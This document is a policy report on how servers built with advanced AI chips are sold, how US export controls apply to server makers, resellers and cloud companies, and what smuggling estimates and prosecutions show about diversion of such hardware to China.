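# Server makers, system integrators and cloud resellers in the control of AI computing power

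## How AI servers are built, sold and subject to export controls

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted their export to China and some other countries. According to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, the controls cover chips produced with US inputs and technology. They therefore apply to chips from Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, even though its suppliers work mainly in Asia.

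The export rules are based on individual chips, but most buyers receive servers. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia (2026) describes its data-centre products as "typically delivered to customers as rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules". Often another company builds the smaller of these into working machines, finds a customer and arranges the shipment. Some of the hardware is diverted or goes missing on the way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the alleged total at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (the unit expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips).

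### From one chip to a rack

The B200 is a processor in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which still made up most of the systems Nvidia shipped in the quarter to July 2026. Production shipments of Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, began the following quarter.

Nvidia designs the B200 but owns no factory to make it. A foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), etches the design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into dies, the small rectangles that hold the circuits. Each B200 uses two dies. Packaging then joins the dies to each other and to stacks of very fast memory. Nvidia uses a TSMC packaging technique called CoWoS, which places the processor and memory side by side on a shared layer of silicon so that data travels only a short distance between them. Nvidia lists SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers.

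The finished package cannot plug directly into a computer, so a manufacturer mounts it on a module, a circuit board that regulates its power and carries its connectors. In the common server design, eight modules then go onto a baseboard, a larger board with switching chips that let the eight processors exchange data at high speed. A server maker can take over from here. It adds ordinary central processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies, cooling and a chassis, installs the low-level software that starts and manages the machine, and tests the result. Several such servers go into a rack with their network switches and cabling.

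Some AI chips reach customers in fewer steps. A manufacturer can mount the chip on a card with a standard connector that fits many ordinary servers, so a customer with a suitable server can buy the card alone. The industry calls both cards and modules accelerators.

Blackwell also comes in a system called the GB200 NVL72, in which a whole rack works as one machine. Each board holds two Blackwell processors and one of Nvidia's own Grace central processors. Two boards fill a tray, and eighteen trays fill a liquid-cooled rack, for a total of 72 AI processors and 36 central processors. Nvidia decides far more of the design than when it sells a baseboard, and the companies downstream spend more of their effort on assembly, cooling, testing and installation.

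Contractors do much of this physical work. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the companies that assemble, test and package its final products. Nvidia (2026) reports in its annual review that it has begun production in the United States, with TSMC making chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL packaging them, and Foxconn and Wistron assembling AI supercomputers in Texas. Most production remains in Asia, though, and a Blackwell server can go from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in a third country without entering the United States.

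### The companies along the way

The industry's labels overlap, and companies use them loosely. This is how they apply here:

| Type of company | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs AI chips and has others manufacture them | Nvidia, AMD |
| Contract manufacturer (ODM) | Builds servers to order for a chip designer, cloud company or server maker, often without choosing the final customer | Foxconn, Wistron |
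| Server maker (OEM) | Builds AI chips into servers and sells them under its own name | Super Micro, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte |
| System integrator | Combines servers, networking, storage and software into a working installation; some also resell hardware | World Wide Technology |
| Distributor | Holds stock and supplies resellers | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics |
| Reseller | Sells to end customers, usually in one country or region | CDW, and a great many smaller firms |
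| Cloud company | Rents out computing power from data centres | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, CoreWeave |

Original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) and original design manufacturers (ODMs) both build servers, but the important difference for export control is commercial. An OEM such as Dell finds its own customers, signs contracts with them and puts its name on the machine. An ODM working under contract may do the same soldering and testing, but for a client that has already decided where the machine will go.

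The largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and run general-purpose clouds for millions of customers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale make most of their money by renting out AI chips. A cloud reseller sells access to computing power that another cloud company owns.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. Super Micro assembles whole racks, which is part of a system integrator's job. Nvidia designs chips but also makes complete servers, sold under its DGX name, and it recently became a customer of some of the clouds it supplies. In the quarter ending in July 2026, it introduced an arrangement in which selected AI clouds buy its hardware and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from them, typically for six years. The clouds may take back that capacity and sell it to others whenever they find a better price. Nvidia's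 commitments under these agreements totaled $36 billion in late July.

This kind of overlap would make it hard to write a legal duty for "server makers" as a class. The current rules avoid the problem because they apply to anyone who exports, whatever type of company it is.

### Four routes to the buyer

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts Nvidia's sales into four routes in *How Banned AI Chips End up in China*, a May 2026 article in the online publication The Substrate. In the first, Nvidia sells accelerators to a distributor, the distributor sells them to a reseller, and the reseller sells them to an end customer or to a local firm that builds servers. A laboratory that wants a few cards for machines it already owns might well buy this way.

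In the second route, complete servers move through the same network. The server maker buys accelerators, builds the machine and sells it to a distributor, and a reseller again deals with the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that there are only a few major distributors, which rarely sell to end customers themselves, while the resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

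In the third route, a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell sells directly to the company that will run the machines. In the fourth, the chip designer sells the server.

The number of sales depends on the route. A server on the second route can be sold four times (designer to server maker, server maker to distributor, distributor to reseller, reseller to customer) before anyone uses it, while a server on the fourth route is sold once. Each extra sale may involve another country's company law and another set of private records, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing the full paper trail of every chip would not be feasible. They suggest that auditors trace random samples instead, chiefly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

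Contract manufacturers make it harder to identify the buyer. A large cloud company may specify its racks and have a manufacturer such as Foxconn buy the Nvidia parts and build them. Nvidia has then formally sold to the manufacturer, but the cloud company is in substance the buyer, and the manufacturer has had no say in who gets the racks.

### What revenue shares show

Grunewald's article also estimates that, as of May 2026, about half of Nvidia's revenue came through cloud companies (hyperscalers and neoclouds) and much less through the best-known server makers, with Super Micro at about 10% and Dell at about 3%.

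Nvidia's accounts provide only a partial check on the estimate for cloud companies, but they suggest it is now too low. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026, of which it classed $48.7 billion, or 51%, as "hyperscale". In the next quarter, revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. A summary of that filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives $60.1 billion for hyperscale, about 52% of the total. That figure excludes neoclouds, which Nvidia counts with industrial and enterprise customers in a second group. This group brought in $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Hyperscalers and neoclouds together therefore make up more than half of revenue. Grunewald's estimate may rest on earlier sales, or on a narrower definition of a cloud company's purchase. The membership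 of the two groups also changes. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company from the second group into hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and restated the earlier figures to match.

A larger problem is that these shares mix two ways of counting. Nvidia classes companies that buy from it as direct customers and those that buy its products through a direct customer as indirect customers. Server makers, contract manufacturers, distributors and system integrators are direct customers, while cloud companies can be either. If Super Micro builds servers for a neocloud, the same dollars can count toward both Super Micro's 10% and the cloud companies' half, so the percentages cannot simply be added.

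Nvidia also does not name its largest direct customers in its accounts. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in July 2026, three of them accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists only two for the whole of the previous fiscal year, at 22% and 14%. Any of the five figures could belong to a manufacturer filling a hyperscaler's order, and the swings between periods are a reason not to rely on any one estimate for long.

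Revenue shares are an even weaker guide to where the machines are. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The published figures do not break down the other 24%. Similarly, the $7.9 billion that Nvidia booked in the July quarter from companies headquartered in China and Hong Kong does not measure hardware delivered to China, and it includes products other than AI chips.

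A small percentage of Nvidia's revenue can also represent a lot of hardware. Its revenue for the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion, so a 3% share is about $6.5 billion and a 10% share is about $21.6 billion. These figures don't show how much of the equipment was later resold or transferred, or how carefully the seller checked the buyer.

### The basic export rules

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each type of controlled item has a classification number. The two most relevant here are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The first digit gives the category, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers.

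The chip category rests on a calculation. BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

*total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length*

BIS counts a chip's highest score across the bit lengths it supports. Under the thresholds BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls in the most tightly controlled group if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 36,000, more than seven times the 4,800 threshold.

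A server or circuit board comes under the computer category, 4A090, if it contains even one chip that meets these limits, so a chip remains controlled after it is assembled into a larger product. According to Nvidia, the government's first restrictions, in August 2022, also covered both the A100 and H100 chips and any systems or boards that incorporated them. Nvidia's list of products that need a licence now ranges from single chips such as the B200 to a whole rack, the GB200 NVL72.

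Whether a seller needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, depends on the destination and the customer as well as the product's classification. The EAR sort countries into groups. As Nvidia described the rules in February 2026, its more powerful products needed a licence for China and for the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam but not Israel. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country need a licence wherever the company takes delivery, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and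 in February 2026 Nvidia still described the scope and timing of a replacement as uncertain.

BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions. In February 2026, for example, the government licensed Nvidia to ship small quantities of the H200, an older and weaker chip than the B200, to particular customers in China. The licence requires the chips to pass first through an inspection in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff on entry. At the time of its annual report, Nvidia had earned nothing under this licence and did not know whether the chips would be allowed into China. It also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast of November 2026, according to secwatch.observer.

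The controls still apply to the goods after the first sale. For example, a server maker might sell a machine with eight B200s to a company that is in a country outside the listed groups and has no parent in a D:5 country. If that company ships the machine on to China, the shipment is a re-export and needs a licence, just as a direct sale to China would. A handover to a new user inside the same country is an in-country transfer, which can also need one. Avellar and Grunewald use "export" to cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. They stress that foreign resellers are liable too because, in the words of US government guidance, "the law follows the goods". The original seller is not liable for a reseller's later conduct unless the seller had "knowledge", a technical term in the EAR, of the planned diversion. Renting gives the customer computing power without moving the hardware,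 and as of July 2026 the EAR did not regulate such access directly.

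## What makes a company a point of leverage

A point of leverage is a company, or a step in the supply chain, through which a rule can change what happens to computing power. A legal duty to prevent diversion achieves little if the company responsible cannot see who is buying or cannot stop the sale.

The idea that a company can be a point of leverage comes from research on "compute governance", the use of computing power to regulate AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, credit Tim Hwang with one of the first discussions of compute governance, in 2018. They argue that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons: large AI data centres are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips can be counted and their performance measured, and a handful of companies dominate several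 steps of production.

Only the last of these is about companies, and it isn't enough to make a company useful to a regulator. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It could halt production of these chips, but it doesn't know who will buy a particular server.

### Six tests

A company has more leverage the better it meets these six tests:

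- Few companies work at its step of the chain, so a regulator can get to know each of them.
- It can see the buyer and the destination, meaning the real user and not only the next firm in line.
- It can withhold something the buyer needs, whether that is delivery or, later, repairs, spare parts and software.
- A government can enforce the law against it, because it has staff, property or sales that courts and agencies can reach.
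- Buyers would struggle to replace it. A refusal changes little if a rival will fill the same order.
- It has an incentive to comply, because a violation would probably cost it more than it would earn.

Adding these criteria up into a score would be misleading, since a company that knows nothing about the buyer cannot make up for it by being the only one of its kind. The result of the replacement test also depends on whether competitors must follow the same rule. A customer that one server maker turns away out of caution goes to a competitor, but if the law requires every server maker to refuse that customer, the test is whether a seller beyond the law's reach can still get chips.

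| Type of company | Few at this step? | Sight of buyer and destination | What it can withhold | Exposure to US law | Hard to replace? | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Yes, chiefly TSMC | Poor: knows the chip designer | All supply, but not one sale | Strong, through US technology and customers | Very | Fairly strong |
| Chip designer | Yes, chiefly Nvidia | Good in direct sales, partial otherwise | Chips, software, support | Strong | Very | Mixed |
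| Server maker | A few large brands, many small builders | Good in direct sales, poor through distributors | Delivery, then repairs and parts | Strong for US firms, uneven elsewhere | Moderately | Mixed |
| Contract manufacturer | A few large ones | Knows its client, often the delivery address | Delivery, at the risk of losing the client | Moderate | Moderately | Mixed |
| Distributor | A few major ones | Knows the reseller, seldom the user | Stock | Strong for US firms | Moderately | Mixed |
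| Reseller | No | Good, if it asks | Delivery | Often weak abroad | No | Weak for small firms with little to lose |
| Cloud company | A few hyperscalers, many neoclouds | Good for as long as the customer rents | Access, at any time | Strong for US firms | Moderately | Mixed |

The entries on incentives are the least certain, because companies rarely publish what they earn from doubtful customers or spend on checking them.

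There are few companies at the top of the table, but they know less about the buyer than the companies further down. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments might enforce an international agreement on AI, conclude that governments could monitor the production of processors, packaging and memory, and in the worst case halt it, because so few firms make them. But this power applies to the whole supply, and a foundry cannot use it to stop one suspicious order of finished servers. A reseller in the buyer's city may know exactly who is buying, but there are many resellers, and a determined buyer can try another.

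Server makers fall in the middle on nearly every test. There are more of them than chip designers and fewer than resellers, and how much they know about the user depends on how the server is sold. A server maker that sells directly to a data-centre operator may discuss power, cooling and installation with it, but one that sells through a distributor may never learn the operator's name.

Cloud companies largely escape this trade-off because they keep the hardware, whereas a server maker loses most of its control over how the hardware is used on delivery. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) begins its case for using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries with the older examples of airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and banks, which keep records and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies already have billing records showing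 how much computing power each customer uses, and they can ration it or cut it off.

Even so, a company that can stop a customer may not want to. Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the conditions for access, warning that cloud companies have a profit motive to grant too much of it. Server makers face a similar conflict. According to Deloitte's *AI infrastructure demand is booming*, Dell's AI server revenue was $16.1 billion in the three months to 1 May 2026, more than eight times the figure a year earlier and 37% of the company's revenue. Growth like this gives sales staff a reason not to question buyers closely. It also means the company would lose a great deal if it were cut off from Nvidia's chips.

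(Dell's figure is hard to square with Grunewald's 3% estimate, which would have meant about $2.9 billion in Nvidia's July quarter. The estimate may be out of date, or Dell's contract manufacturers may buy some of the chips.)

After US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026, Futurum Group's *Will Supermicro’s Legal Crisis Shift Server Market Share* considered whether Nvidia might redirect some of the company's chips to Dell and HPE. The risk of losing supply gives server makers a stronger reason to comply, but the possibility of redirecting chips also suggests that neither Nvidia nor server buyers depend on any one server maker.

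### Have researchers overlooked server makers?

The best-known work on compute governance can give the impression that researchers have overlooked these companies. Sastry and colleagues point to TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and the large cloud companies to show how concentrated the industry is. Their diagram of the supply chain goes from the design, fabrication and testing of chips straight to the data centres where chips accumulate, and omits the step in which a company builds the chips into a server and finds a buyer for it.

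One proposal by Sastry and colleagues, an international registry of AI chips, does cover server makers. Chip producers, sellers (which include server makers) and resellers would report each transfer, so that auditors could find out where a chip went missing and who was responsible. But the companies that Sastry and colleagues say might help run the registry are fabrication plants, assembly and test firms, and end users such as cloud companies. In the chip industry, "assembly" normally means packaging chips rather than building servers, so the list probably leaves out server makers.

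Heim and colleagues describe cloud companies as passing on computing power in the form of hardware "often acquired from other firms", but they focus on how that computing power is then used. They want to know who is training the most powerful models, how much computing power the training takes and whether the developer is following the rules. A cloud company can help answer these questions, but a server maker mostly cannot because it does not see what its machines are running. They also present cloud oversight as a more precise alternative to controls on chip exports. Their subject explains their lack of attention to server makers, so that lack tells us little about how useful server makers would be against smuggling.

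US policy took a similar direction in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained very large models and report them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Legal scholars have continued to examine the role of cloud companies. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, considers whether governments could make these companies inspect and disclose what their customers are doing.

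Research on international agreements focuses more on the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. They would locate the chips at a starting point, such as the fabrication plant, and monitor them from there. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise want to follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, again without a separate step for building the server.

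Koopmanschap and Barten also compare eight earlier proposals for agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only two contain a measure to detect illegal trade in chips. This may largely explain why server makers are so rarely discussed, since they are useful to a regulator mainly for preventing diversion.

There are exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions server assembly only in passing, in a list of production steps to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives most of the monitoring to cloud companies and to the chips themselves. But it also identifies the problem that makes sellers important, which is that export controls rely on someone being able to check the user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries,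 but provide no means of doing either.

Avellar and Grunewald go furthest, naming Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as companies that users buy from and treating exporters as one of three groups that could carry out checks, along with BIS and independent auditors. But their ten proposed methods are for exporters and auditors in general, and none makes special use of what a server maker knows.

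The export rules have always covered server makers as exporters, and by 2026 researchers on export enforcement were discussing them by name, so "overlooked" is too strong. The word better describes how the broader literature on compute governance treated them, especially in 2024. The research still lacks a detailed account of what server makers in particular could do.

### The argument for stricter duties

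The case for giving server makers stricter duties rests on five premises:

1. Much of the diverted hardware passes through server makers.
2. Server makers hold information that other companies and the government lack.
3. They can stop a suspect sale.
4. They are few enough to supervise.
5. Duties on them would reduce diversion, not merely move it.

If all five are true, stricter duties would keep some hardware away from prohibited users. Those duties might still be a poor choice, because a duty on Nvidia or on cloud companies could achieve more at a lower cost.

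Diverted chips can "pass through" a server maker in two senses. In the first, the maker built the server that contained them, and server makers built almost every complete server that has been smuggled. In the second, more useful sense, the maker also had a real chance to prevent the diversion. It had that chance only if it sold the server to the company that diverted it, or could see that a distributor was selling it to that company. The premise would fail in the second sense if most diverted chips travelled as loose cards and modules, or in servers that an honest first buyer later resold. The best evidence would be a large sample of diverted machines, traced by serial number back to their first sale.

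Outsiders lack full information about who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, leaving about 3.4 million with a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The companies that sold those chips presumably kept invoices. Server makers could also help inspectors, who need to know which machines should be in a building before they can tell whether any are missing. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the export filings BIS holds show what a company has shipped over time, not what is on a site now. A server maker's list of serial numbers and delivery addresses would at least give an inspector a starting point.

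Server makers would have little to add, however, if Nvidia already collected the same details from them. They would also have little to add if their files on diverted machines contained only a distributor's name, or forgeries that nobody could reasonably have detected.

Any seller can refuse to ship, so the premise about stopping a sale is narrowly true, but it matters only if warning signs appear before shipment. If investigators found that most diverters looked respectable until the servers arrived and then ran them for years without asking for a repair, the server maker's power to refuse would have been useless. Evidence that staff saw warning signs before shipment and went ahead would support the premise.

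Whether server makers are "few enough" depends partly on who supervises them. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully close the gap. Such an agency might be able to review the procedures of a few large companies but not their individual orders. The premise that server makers are few enough would also fail if many controlled chips went to small local firms that buy accelerators from resellers and build the servers themselves.

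The premise about reducing diversion is the hardest to test. A drop in smuggling through the large server makers would not be enough to confirm it, because smugglers might have moved to other sellers. An equal rise in smuggling elsewhere, through loose cards, second-hand machines or servers from foreign makers, would be evidence against it. If only some of the smuggling moved, the premise would still hold, since the total would have fallen. Avellar and Grunewald apply a similar standard to verification, which they consider worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even when evasion remains possible.

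These last two premises are also in tension. A duty that covers only the largest server makers is easy to supervise but also easy to avoid. Extending it to every small builder would close some of the ways around it, but BIS would then have far more companies to watch.

### Contract manufacturers, Nvidia's own servers and Inspur

Contract manufacturers, which may never choose the final buyer, are a large exception. The anonymous website The Machine Behind AI puts their direct sales at $66.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 59.4% of the market for servers of all kinds. It lists Quanta, Foxconn, Wiwynn and Inventec as the main suppliers, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as their customers. When Foxconn builds racks to Microsoft's order, asking Foxconn to investigate the buyer would add very little, because Microsoft is well known and will normally run the machines itself.

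Foundries are in a similar position, and the United States already requires them to check the companies they work for. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that to export certain advanced chips without a licence, a foundry or packaging firm must obtain an attestation (a signed assurance about the chip) from an approved designer or manufacturer. If the firm does not have one, BIS may refuse the export even if the chip is not powerful enough to fall under the AI controls. The rule is meant to ensure that companies classify chips correctly and to give the government information about the firms that design and package them.

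A comparable duty could require contract manufacturers to confirm that a client is authorised to receive the chips, record the serial numbers and ship only to the declared address. But while a foundry can examine a chip's design, a contract manufacturer cannot tell from a server where it will be in six months, so it is better placed to keep records than to judge the final user.

When a manufacturer's client is a little-known cloud company, there is a good argument for giving the manufacturer the same duties as a server maker. Although it did not choose the final user, it chose the client, and it may be the only established business involved in the sale.

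When Nvidia sells a DGX machine directly, it meets most of the six tests better than Dell or Super Micro would. A duty written only for companies that put other firms' chips into servers would leave out those sales and give Nvidia a commercial advantage. Placing the duty on whoever sells the complete system would make more sense. Nvidia also has leverage over server makers because it decides how many chips each one receives. It could require better customer checks as a condition of supply, even for sales in which it doesn't deal with the buyer.

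Inspur is a large Chinese server maker whose parent group the United States put on the Entity List in March 2023. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled US goods to organisations on that list. Inspur may know its customers well and be able to refuse them, but it fails the tests of law and incentive. Many of those customers are companies that the controls are meant to keep from getting the chips. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work when told to, which would make any promise to report to Washington hard to rely on.

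For US export control, then, Inspur is a restricted buyer and not a possible supervisor. The US has leverage over the companies that could sell Inspur chips, but only for chips that are subject to US law, and China has a growing chip industry of its own.

Washington has more leverage over some Chinese-owned companies than others. Lenovo is incorporated in Hong Kong but sells a great deal in the United States and Europe, so Washington can threaten business that Lenovo would not want to lose. How far such a company would comply with a duty depends on how much it values those markets and whether Beijing would let it.

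## How restricted servers reach China: estimates and prosecutions

The case for stricter duties on server makers depends partly on how much hardware smugglers get into China and who sold it to them. Researchers have estimated the total from press reports, court papers and a lot of guesswork. Criminal cases give much more detail about particular sales, but there are only a few.

### Epoch AI's estimate

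Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate. Epoch is 90% confident that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 466,000 physical chips, since a newer processor such as the B200 counts as more than one H100. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's computing power. The estimate excludes Chinese customers' remote use of chips in other countries, which is generally legal.

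Epoch's researchers estimated total chip smuggling twice, once from the chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from those reaching buyers in China, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

Epoch's first estimate counts the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. It totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two entries: the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, which Epoch counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at 111,000. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This inventory gap is much weaker evidence than an indictment, and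 Epoch's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

The researchers then adjusted the list in two directions:

*smuggled total = alleged amount × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share that came to light*

Single values give a rough version of the calculation. If three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, the 282,000 falls to about 190,000. If 80% of the remaining allegations are accurate, about 150,000 are left, and if those are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's simulation instead draws each number repeatedly at random from a range, and its median result is about 530,000.

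The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch's range is 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. With the same 150,000, a rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.5 million, and 80% would imply about 190,000. Epoch's central guess of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch expects the rate to be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching one exporter can expose that exporter's earlier shipments. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips.

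The second estimate is based on sales within China, where selling these chips is not illegal and vendors advertise them. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raises the result because some users probably arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

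Adding the two estimates would count most chips twice, so Epoch averages them, giving more weight to the first. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in China between April and July 2025, and US prosecutors say $510 million of Super Micro's servers reached China in April and May of that year. These two figures may also count some of the same chips. The newspaper mentioned Super Micro repeatedly, and also Dell and Asus, but did not give each company's share.

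Averaging the two estimates produces a range whose lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000). Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. This would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Other estimates agree with Epoch's, but they are not independent of it. Epoch took its method for counting vendors from Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald has also estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and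 a half of China's capacity to train AI models in one year, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. These estimates all suggest that smuggling is large enough to matter, but they don't show what share of the hardware came from server makers.

### The US prosecutions

Court cases identify sellers, or at least describe them. The table omits the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, in which one of the three defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

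| Defendants | Seller | Goods | Intermediary | Route to China | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Unnamed California hardware company | 750 servers, then 500 more; neither sale went through | Two Thai companies, named as the buyers | Thailand (planned) | About $170 million for the first order | Charged March 2026 |
| Hsu, Hao Global, Gong and Yuan | Lenovo; also a vendor in Massachusetts | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered; 1,776 chips reached China | Hao Global, a Texas shell company | Singapore and Hong Kong, later Canada | About $160 million | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
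| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Raymond's Alabama electronics company | 400 A100s exported; 10 HPE supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Janford Realtor, a Florida front company | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China | Charged November 2025 |
| Geng and Yang | Probably a server maker | AI chips, including H100s | ALX Solutions, California | Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Arrested August 2025 |
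| Lui | Not named | Servers with restricted chips | EarthMade Computer, California | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Arrested October 2026 |

Except for the facts Hsu and Hao Global admitted, these are allegations. Some of the cases may also have progressed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a summary from 1 December, mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the cases involved.

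The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English shows most clearly how a seller checks its buyers. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, in the name of a Thai company in October 2023. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million toward them in January 2024.

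That month, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of an upcoming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chip designer tried and failed to verify the supposed end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through. Two months later English asked the same seller for another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order also failed.

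The doubts about the buyer came from checks that went beyond English's signed certificate, which was no safeguard in this case. The three had expected paperwork to be enough. When Kelly passed on a request for details of the company's customers and revenue, English replied that the answers were already faked. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also describes another exchange, in which Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message seeking new partners.

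Lenovo's checks did not stop Alan Hao Hsu from buying H100 baseboards for a company in Shenzhen. The Wire China, which examined the court documents, reports that Hsu used Hao Global to buy 60 of the boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, and they travelled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong.

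Hsu's next order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million, this time supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents intercepted the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025. The ring then began sending hardware to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". Investigators say the ring exported these goods to Canada as "adapters". In May, after receiving information about pallets of Nvidia processors in a New Jersey warehouse, BIS sent in an undercover agent and removed the hardware. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken it, and one of their associates paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account.

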